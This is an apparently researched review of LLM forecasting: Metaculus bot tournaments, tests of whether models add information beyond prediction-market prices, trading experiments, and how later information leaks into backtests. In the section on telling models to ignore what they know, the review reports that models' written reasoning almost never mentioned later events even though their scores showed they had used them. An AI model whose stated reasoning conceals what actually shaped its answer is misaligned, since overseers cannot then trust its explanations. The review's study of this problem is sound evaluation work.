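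Suppose the Pros' true lead is exactly 1.25 points, and Metaculus wants an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The lead must then be about 2.8 standard errors, so the number of questions must be

(2.8 × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650.

At 99 questions a round, that would take almost 17 rounds, or more than five years, and no bot team would stay the same for that long. A single round would reliably detect only a lead of about 5 points or more.

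The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.82 in spring. A Pro lead of 5 points would also fit the summer data, and the p-value is not the probability that the teams are equal.

The spring questions covered 17 categories, from geopolitics and law to sports and cryptocurrencies, so the 99 that the Pros answered average about six per category. Even with a larger sample of the same kind, a close overall score could hide a large gap on wars or legislation. Good Judgment also points out that the questions are all short-term, which limits the conclusions they can support. The spring questions all resolved between January and May, so they provide no evidence about forecasts over two or five years.

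### Individuals, small teams and large pools

Individual Pros have kept more of their lead over bots than the Pro team has. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together in the second quarter of 2025, the ten Pros took the first ten places. In spring 2026, Pros took the first nine places and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth. By summer, according to Wilson, Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten.

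These rankings are noisier than the team result. In spring, manticAI came fourth among bots on all questions but ninth on the 99 that the Pros also answered. The rankings also use total points, so answering fewer questions can lower a bot's rank. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, which would have put it among the leading Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th.

Pooling forecasts accounts for much of why the bots, as a team, nearly tied the Pro team. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and the official ten-bot team scored −1.25. Most of the gain came from adding the second bot. The differences among teams of two to ten are too small to show which size is best.

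Larger pools did worse, with accuracy starting to fall at around ten bots and levelling off at about 50. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, about as far behind the Pros as the ten best bots had been in 2024. Averaging cannot cancel errors that most bots share, and many lower-ranked bots have weak models or poor research. Metaculus enters dozens of bots, some on older models, to compare them. An agency that wants several forecasts should therefore pick a few systems with good records, and it gains little by adding more just to enlarge the pool.

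### What the winning bots did

In mid-2025, elaborate scaffolds seemed to matter little. Metaculus's own bots use a simple scaffold that runs a news search, gives the results to a model with a prompt of about 30 lines, makes five forecasts and combines them. The prompt includes instructions to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario for each possible answer, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The best of these bots placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four rounds. One reason is that few competitors used OpenAI's o3, the best model available in the spring of 2025, because it was expensive.

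Once nearly every bot used a leading model, scaffolds began to account for differences in performance. The best plain bot came 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In a synthesis of its own research, Metaculus estimated that the top five bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot on the same model by 5 to 11 peer points per question in fall 2025, which it equated to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the top five bots in a large field were likely lucky as well as good.

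GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several research processes at once and combines repeated forecasts. It also screenshots the web pages used to resolve each question so that a model can read them. Panshul42, which won in the second quarter of 2025, writes one report on how often similar events have happened and another on the details of the case, then combines five forecasts from three models.

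Surveys of bot makers suggest that such habits are common among the winners. In the fall 2025 survey, 86% of prize winners combined several forecasts. Winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. Of the top 15, 40% rigorously calculated base rates (how often similar events have happened), compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. However, people who do one of these things tend to do the others too, and spend more money. In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus tested 33 features on about 42 bots, and none remained significant after it corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, one or two of 33 useless features would be expected to appear significant by chance.

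Metaculus's own bots provide better evidence about causes, because Metaculus can change one component and keep the rest the same. In spring 2026, it ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average peer score, for example, rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The same change had given mixed results a year earlier. Changing the search provider made no clear difference in a test of eleven bots that shared the same model.

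Some of the gains come from avoiding large losses. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error, and bot makers often report that their systems mistake an open question for one that has already resolved and answer with near certainty. About 38% of the fall 2025 winners guarded against this by capping their probabilities. Metaculus accepts forecasts up to 99.9%. Compared with a forecast of 99.9%, a forecast of 97% scores about 3 points lower when it is right and 340 points higher when it is wrong. A 97% cap therefore raises a bot's average score if more than about one in 115 of the forecasts it would have made at 99.9% is wrong.

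### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, three times a year. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Forecasters compete for months and can update their answers as news arrives. This is closer to how an analyst follows a crisis than a 90-minute window is.

AI systems have climbed the Cup's rankings. The London startup Mantic came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth in the fall. In spring 2026 a system from another company, Preseen, came third, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, the bot laertes led with 661 points and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

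First place in a single Cup depends heavily on luck. On 20 August, laertes was 40 points ahead of the person in second place, benshindel. A forecaster loses that much by holding 40% instead of 60% throughout one question that resolves "yes". The spring Cup had only about fifty questions (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*), and few of its top ten were near the top again in summer. For comparison, in the spring contest against the Pros, the best bot's average score had a margin of error of about 6 points on 94 questions. On fifty questions the margin would be about 8 points, wider than the gap between first and eleventh place in that contest.

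The ranking also rewards effort. A forecaster's rank depends on the sum of their peer scores over each question's lifetime, and they score zero on a question until they answer it. Bots can answer every question as soon as it opens and check the news every day, which few people with jobs can do. One of Metaculus's plain bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3% of a field of 1,130 people. Only 54 of those people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and compared with them, the bot ranked slightly below the middle.

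De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has a stake in its success, calls the Cups "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Luck does not easily explain the whole pattern, though, and the repeated high finishes are better evidence of skill than the single win. Mantic was in the top ten in summer and fall 2025 and was fifth in the August 2026 standings. Metaculus also chose laertes as one of the ten bots for its spring team against the Pros.

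## Do models add anything to prediction-market prices?

Anyone can look up a prediction-market price for free, so where a price exists, an LLM forecaster is worth consulting only if it improves on that price. A good Brier score doesn't show this, because a model that has seen the price can score well by repeating it.

### Why the price is hard to beat

A trader who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which pushes the price towards the trader's estimate, so prices respond quickly to news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes a contract on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk announced in June that the release was about a week away, the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. Markets also have a good long-run record. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the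 Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information, because then nobody would have a reason to pay for research. Some mispricing has to remain as the reward for finding it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) applies this argument to prediction markets. But the possible gain over a heavily traded market is small, about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025 was 0.02.

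### Repeating the price

Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the ten-day-old market prices that ForecastBench gave it. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its typical forecast was within half a percentage point of the price. This was enough to make it the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

Dominus used a natural experiment to measure how much seeing the market price helps a model. The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own plain models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. Without it, they scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments lowered the score.

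Superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Seeing a price makes it harder to work out afterwards what a forecaster added, though it doesn't put an honest forecaster at a disadvantage.

Suppose ten contracts each trade at 40 cents and four of them pay out. One model copies the price and submits 40% for all ten. A second moves each price up or down by 10 points, chosen by coin toss. A third also moves each price by 10 points, but in the right direction for three of the four events that happen and five of the six that don't. A fourth isn't given the prices and is overconfident. It gives 90% to five contracts, three of which pay out, and 10% to the other five, one of which pays out.

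| Forecaster | Brier score alone | Brier score when averaged with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Random nudger | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| Informed nudger | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| Overconfident model | 0.250 | 0.203 |

Randomly moving a forecast away from the market price worsens its Brier score, on average, by the square of the move. A ten-point move adds 0.01 and a one-point move adds 0.0001, so a model that copies the price with a little noise scores almost as well as the market. An overconfident model can have the same score as one that adds random noise to the price, but only the overconfident model is useful to someone who already has the price, because averaging its forecast with the price gives a better forecast than either alone.

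This is the test of whether a forecast adds information. Let *M* be the model's Brier score, *P* the price's Brier score, and *C* the average over all questions of the model's error multiplied by the price's error, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. A blend that puts weight *w* on the model scores

*w*²*M* + (1 − *w*)²*P* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*.

A positive weight on the model can improve on the price only if *C* is smaller than *P*, and the best weight is then (*P* − *C*) / (*M* + *P* − 2*C*). For the random nudger, *C* and *P* are both 0.24, so the best weight is zero. For the overconfident model, *C* is 0.16 and the best weight is 47%. A model can therefore improve on the market price even if it is less accurate than the market, provided it makes different mistakes.

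### The August 2026 reanalysis of ForecastBench

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the price and none was reliably better. Without that correction, two entries beat the price at the usual 95% level, Cassi's system by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that were close enough to the market that they might have had no edge either way.

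Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without it, the p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out in July for ranking high on market questions, and the reanalysis uses many of the same questions.

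The test is also slightly harsher than Dominus's description, which says the 442 did worse than the price they were shown. The calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is about ten days newer and scores about 0.008 better, so some of the 442 may have matched the price in their prompts. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than an entry that simply copied it.

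The institute does not appear to have published a reply, but it did answer Dominus's questions about the scoring and explained that systems with search tools should be compared with the newer price. It may have little to dispute, since Dominus credits it with disclosing each of these effects first and objects mainly to how other people repeat its parity claim.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, applies a version of the combination test to the same benchmark. It compares a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone with one that also uses the LLM's forecast, and measures how much more probability the second gives to what happened. Across 25 rounds and 370,972 forecasts, adding the LLM's forecast raised that probability by about 0.1% in relative terms, and models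 from 2026 did no better than models from 2024. Adding a superforecaster's forecast in the 2024 round raised it by about 9.5%. These figures exclude the small gain expected by chance from adding even a worthless predictor.

The contrast between LLMs and superforecasters rests on one round and 56 questions. When Vaticinus Research scored both groups on those questions, the 95% interval for the gap ran from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The age of the market price probably matters too. On almost the same questions, the market's Brier score is 0.131 in Vaticinus Research's preprint and 0.100 in Dominus's analysis. If Vaticinus Research used the older price, part of the superforecasters' advantage comes from having ten more days of news. The result for LLMs covers mainly plain models. Outside teams' systems, some of which search the web, added slightly more, but that gain disappeared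 when Vaticinus Research removed the best round.

### ForecastGym: the same evidence and no price

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) hid the market price so that models couldn't copy it, and gave every model the same evidence. They started with 6,754 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets. They kept questions that were due to close in 48 hours to 14 days, were priced between 10% and 90%, and had clear rules. From the 279 that remained, they chose 150, with no more than one per event.

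Collection began on 14 September 2026. Every two days, a language model wrote up to four search queries for each open question, covering how the question would resolve, the latest news, how often similar events occur, and reasons the likely outcome might not happen. The researchers sent the queries to four commercial search services (Tavily, Exa, Parallel and Serper, which returns Google's results) and saved the results. Each service could also receive up to two follow-up queries where its results left gaps. This produced 614 snapshots and about 131,000 search results.

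They saved the search results as they went because searching later for old evidence is unreliable. When they reran searches for 60 settled questions with date filters on, one service's results all but revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions.

Once the outcomes were known, each model read the snapshots in order and gave a probability at each one, carrying forward its previous forecast and a short set of notes. The software first removed any item that showed the question's market price or was dated after the snapshot. All four main models came out before collection began, so none could have learned the outcomes in training. The researchers added GPT-6.1 Sol, a later release, as a check.

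| Forecaster | Brier score without evidence | Brier score with evidence | Forecasts on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 | 65% |
| Market price | – | 0.176 | 72% |

These scores are for the last forecast on each of the 144 settled questions. All the models trailed the market, and without evidence they all did worse than answering 50% every time. The market's prices at the start of collection scored 0.215, so the models, with up to two weeks of extra news, were about as accurate as the market had been on the first day.

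The models nearly matched the market on sports results, which made up more than half of the forecasts. Almost all of the gap between them came from other subjects, including cultural questions such as album sales and review scores. The average of the four models was as well calibrated as the market but about half as good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Tao and colleagues had a language model examine the 111 forecasts that trailed the market by the most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the models' evidence as to facts the models misread. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. In a case of misreading, each model read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 transits in a week, when the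 question required more than 225. Three of them still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%. Before the Norwegian central bank's September decision, all four models became less confident of a rate rise because they kept emphasizing softer inflation in their notes. The market became more confident, and the bank raised rates.

Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, from 0.212 with Parallel to 0.255 with Serper, while the best and worst of the four models differed by only 0.027. Serper accounts for most of the gap between services, since the other three were within 0.006 of one another. A poor search service could therefore hurt an agency's forecasts more than the wrong model would, but choosing among the three better services would make little difference.

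Blending the models with the price did not help either. The average of the four models scored 0.219. Blends that gave this average half or a fifth of the weight, and the price the rest, scored 0.189 and 0.179, both worse than the price's 0.176. Putting these figures into the formula above gives a *C* of about 0.181, slightly higher than the price's score, so no weight on the models would have improved the final forecasts.

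The test is limited evidence about policy questions. Only 41 of the 150 questions were outside sports and culture, and all closed within two weeks. The models also read search extracts rather than full pages, and made one forecast per snapshot, whereas the best tournament bots combine many forecasts.

### The AIA Forecaster: a small gain from combining

Alur and colleagues tested a more elaborate system on questions closer to an official's concerns. They took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and asked the system for a forecast on five dates before each market closed. The five questions on each market share an outcome, so the 1,610 questions carry less information than the same number of separate markets would.

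The AIA Forecaster sends ten agents to search the news independently. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches to settle them. The system's developers found that language models hedge too much, so the last step pushes the probability away from 50%, much as the Good Judgment Project did with its pooled forecasts.

The system scored 0.126, compared with 0.132 for OpenAI's o3 model alone and 0.111 for the market price, which the system could not see. The best blend of the system and the price scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the system (95% interval 12% to 47%). In the formula, *C* was about 0.096, well below the price's 0.111, because the system made different mistakes from the market often enough for the blend to improve on the price.

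On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 and the market price scored 0.097 (lower is better). Blending the two was slightly worse than using the forecaster alone. These questions also show why search matters. A model given the price but no search scored 0.103, worse than the price alone, as also happened in Dominus's paired runs.

All of these results come from backtests, and leakage is a particular danger for the combination test. A price from April 2025 contains no information from May, so a leaked May article would look like information the market lacked. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. The gain from blending is only about 0.005. A blend with a third of its weight on the system would gain that much from leakage alone if leaks revealed the answer on about 3% of all forecasts, and the price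 on those forecasts was near 50%. Their checks on the effect of leakage changed the score by less than 0.6%, but used ForecastBench questions, not the 1,610 questions.

In a live test in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 on the 64 markets that closed in time, too few to tell the two apart. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, says the report rules out leakage and luck better than any other report claiming parity, but still not well enough.

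Other studies are similarly split. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), blending a model with the price improved forecasts of whether a company would mention a given word on an earnings call, but this is a narrow kind of question for which past transcripts are unusually good evidence. In *TimeSeek* (2026), no pair of models beat the market overall, though models came closest when the price was near 50%. Officials have the most reason to use a model alongside the price in those cases, and the least when the price is close to 0% or 100%.

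### Trading profits

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market on average can still make money by choosing which markets to enter. Tao and colleagues tested this by simulating a $1 bet whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five points. Selling at the next snapshot lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, because prices tended to move away from the model's forecast. Holding to settlement lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar, with intervals wide enough to include a profit.

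The largest published test with real money, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets instead of working from a fixed list, but they traded there for only the last four weeks. Results were unrelated to how much research a model did. The models had basic tools, so the losses are weak evidence about specialised systems.

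Bet size matters too. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 58 trades that their agent's forecasts had suggested. Flat $10 bets lost 10.7%, and bets in proportion to the agent's disagreement with the price lost 55.5%, because the largest disagreements were often the agent's largest mistakes. Filters and strict risk limits cut the loss on flat bets to 4.7%. The only profitable version, which gained 15.9%, kept those safeguards and sized its bets with a cautious form of a standard betting formula. The agent's public trading account showed a gain of $53.92 over 20 predictions, which is far too few to show skill.

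The most striking claims have no published record behind them. One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both. Turning $35 into $2 million by luck would take almost sixteen double-or-nothing wins in a row, so if the first story is accurate, the system very probably had an edge. But founders whose bots lost everything have no reason to mention it at a conference, and a profit can come from speed and diligence across hundreds of small markets that few people watch. The first founder said he could not repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

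## How later information gets into tests on past events

Researchers test LLM forecasters on past events mainly because live tests take so long. The questions in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took 42 days to resolve on average, so a developer testing live on similar questions would wait about six weeks for each comparison of two prompts. A backtest avoids the wait, but it is valid only if there is no leakage, meaning that no information from after the forecast date reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that leakage is common and hard to notice.

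### A careful backtest

Halawi and colleagues took more care than most to keep later information out of their test. They used 914 questions from five forecasting sites, all opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' stated training cutoffs. For each question, the system searched a news archive for articles published between the opening date and a simulated forecast date, then made its forecast as if on that date.

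Even the choice of simulated dates can reveal an outcome. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if it happens. If researchers spread the simulated dates between opening and resolution, the dates would cluster well before the deadline on questions that resolved "yes" early, and a system could learn to treat an early date as a hint. Halawi and colleagues instead spaced five dates between opening and scheduled closing. For example, one question in the collection asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by the end of April 2023. It opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, and the five dates fell 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after opening. The rocket flew on 20 April, so they dropped the dates after the launch, which left two.

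The system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.208 for the best model without search and 0.149 for the crowd. Halawi and colleagues report that the system beat the crowd in some settings. In the most favourable one, which covered 22% of forecasts, the crowd was unsure, the forecast came early and the search had found at least five articles. The system scored 0.240 there and the crowd 0.247, so neither did much better than answering 50% every time. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters and so has a stake, rates Halawi and colleagues' paper as the best of four such papers. It still objects that the paper's title could mislead readers, because the 0.03 gap between the system and the crowd is large.

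### Outcomes the model learned in training

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish training cutoffs to warn users that answers may be out of date, and do not guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. The software around a model can also give it newer facts. The hidden instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot, whose stated cutoff was November 2024, reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

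Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco, although the governments did not announce the meeting until 8 November. They add that this may not be leakage, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

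*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all on financial facts that became public in that month. Models answered without any sources. A model's accuracy drops when the questions reach months it knows little about, and the researchers looked for the first month of lower accuracy.

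| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

A backtest of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions from March to May 2026 would therefore risk testing its memory. It is uncertain how far Sol's knowledge extends past its stated cutoff, since resampling the questions gave dates from March to June. Even when a model's estimated cutoff matches the stated one, it may know some later facts. For example, Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 but its training data ends in July 2025, so the model may know some facts from the months in between.

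A model's stated training cutoff can also be later than its real one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, reports that measured cutoffs for 2026 models came three to six months before the stated ones. Researchers who rely on a date that is too late throw away some usable questions, whereas a date that is too early leads them to test the model on events covered in its training data, which inflates its score.

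A model's stated training cutoff may be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used questions about dated events to estimate that xAI's Grok 4 had good knowledge up to late 2024, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023.

The only safe starting point for test questions is the model's release date, though researchers who accept some risk can start a few months after the stated cutoff. Either choice leaves few questions, because developers now release models soon after their training data ends. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026, about a month after its measured knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that shorter windows also push researchers towards short-term questions, and skill on those may not carry over to questions about the next two years.

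### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If models could set aside later knowledge when told to, researchers could test them on any resolved question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. The 201 older questions had resolved before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the other 276 were meant to have resolved after all of them. The researchers told each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

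The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The remaining gap was 0.010 for business and 0.111 for politics and geopolitics, and the latter is larger than the difference between superforecasters and untrained individuals in the Good Judgment Project. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models remember elections and wars especially well because the press covers them heavily, but they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the pattern makes backtests less reliable for choosing a system to forecast foreign policy.

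Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gap hardly changed, yet an automated check found no reference to later events in over 98% of the answers. Human reviewers agreed with the check on 94% of a small sample. Models trained to reason at length before answering had a larger gap (0.097) than the others (0.067), although their reasoning appeared to refer to later events slightly less often.

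A model's explanation sometimes shows that it used later information. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% because Turkey and Hungary had ratified, which they did in March 2023. The explanation can also leave this unclear. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that past conflicts suggested 10% to 20% and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire, but a careful forecaster might have made the same adjustment without knowing that.

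Li, Wang and colleagues checked in two ways whether the later questions were simply harder. They first looked at people's forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. The Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so people found the two sets about equally hard. The models scored 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The paper labels the 0.11 as a score under the instruction, but its other figures suggest that the models got it without the instruction.

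The researchers also used a natural experiment. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, which was in September 2024. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 compared with 0.21, so its lead in late 2024 did not come from greater skill. Each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

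The comparison covers only two models and one quarter, and the paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. DeepSeek-V3.2 might also have done better partly because it knew more about the background to late 2024, without remembering the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) calls this effect recency and tries to estimate it separately. But for a forecast that is supposed to date from January 2023, knowledge of either the background or the outcomes is leakage.

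Both sets of questions also seem to overlap with some models' training data. The paper's example of an unknown event is an Israel-Lebanon ceasefire by 1 January 2025, which is no later than Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated cutoff. If the newer set contains more such questions, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

A model that can recall an outcome does not always use it when forecasting. In *FinCutBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol recalled company earnings correctly 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge faded, and 31% for later ones. The researchers then gave it only the documents available before each quarter began and asked for a forecast. Its error rose in the later period, but so did the error of an older model that could not have known either set of results, and the two increases did not differ significantly. On another task, ranking US shares by expected return, the tested models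 did get worse relative to the older one after their knowledge ran out. The size of the effect therefore can't be assumed to be the same across tasks.

### Search results from after the simulated date

Most LLM forecasters search the web, so a backtest also has to keep later pages out of the results, usually with the search engine's own date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they set the filter to the day it opened, collected roughly 100 pages, and had a language model rate each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

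| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the date | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hints at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

A check against 134 human-rated pages suggests these figures are roughly right. The model's rating matched the human rating for 76% of the pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The date-filtered searches that Tao and colleagues reran for *ForecastGym* leaked outcomes in the same way.

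El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter.

- **Page updates.** One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, and the filter date was 11 November 2021. Google returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017. Its owners had kept it up to date, so it listed launches up to 2023.
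- **Related articles.** For the same question, Google returned an article from 2016 whose text was harmless. A box of related stories on the page mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** For a question on whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one page carried a note that its last update was in 2020. Its text described Finland joining in 2023. Checking the date printed on each page therefore doesn't solve the problem.
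- **Missing events.** A question asked whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, from which a model could infer the answer.

Such pages make a large difference to the score. The researchers took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page giving the answer, and asked a model with an earlier training cutoff to forecast them. With only clean pages, the model scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244). With only the pages that revealed or strongly hinted at the answer, about five per question, it scored 0.108.

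Those 93 questions are the worst cases, so leaks would improve the score on a whole backtest by less. If they improved it by this much on the 41% of questions where Google reveals the answer and had no effect on the rest, the average Brier score would fall by about 0.055, nearly twice the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd. A real system might miss some leaks among dozens of harmless pages, but it would also benefit from strong hints on other questions. Older questions are more exposed because their pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 and 2022 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

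Search engines can leak later information even when every page they return is genuinely old, because they use present-day knowledge to rank old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with the dates restricted to before 2020. The results were full of US politics, including an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, although most people had no reason to link that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" before December 2018 showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently. By contrast, a search for "June 18" before 2022 returned ordinary results about the date.

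If a war has broken out, Google may rank articles that predicted it above those that dismissed the risk. This ranking can hint at the outcome to a forecaster even if every article was published before the war. Paleka and colleagues regard their examples of this effect as strong hints rather than proof, since nobody outside Google can see how it would have ranked the articles at the time.

Removing suspicious articles helps, but it can also bias the test. Suppose an article argued in March that a ceasefire was unlikely, and its editors added a line in May saying the two sides had signed one. A filter that finds the added line removes the whole article, so the model never sees the argument that would have misled it. The model's score then improves even though the filter worked as intended.

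Databases can also contain information added after the forecast date. In 2002, the energy company Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many financial databases show only the new figures. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a study of whether models can predict which cancer trials will finish, warns that what looks like a feature of a trial's design may enter the record only after the outcome is known. Researchers can check the original entry because the US trial registry keeps every past version. Official statistics and conflict counts also change after publication, so a backtest on them needs the figures as they stood on the forecast date.

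### Questions that give away their own answers

Paleka and colleagues illustrate another form of leakage with a time traveller from 2035, who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and says they already know the answer. The answer must be "yes", because nobody in 2035 could yet be sure of "no".

When researchers build a backtest only from questions that have already resolved, a question's inclusion can give away its answer. Suppose a site asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in April 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question with a known answer, that answer must be "no". Halawi and colleagues' data include a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the war had begun.

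Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in a 2025 dataset called PROPHET. The effect on Halawi and colleagues' results is probably small. A forecaster that recognised all of these questions, and would otherwise have answered 50%, would improve its average Brier score by about 0.01, a third of the gap between their system's score and the crowd's. It would also have to know that it was being tested on past events and roughly when the test was taking place. Keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been known by the time of the test avoids the problem, but leaves a smaller set of shorter-term questions.

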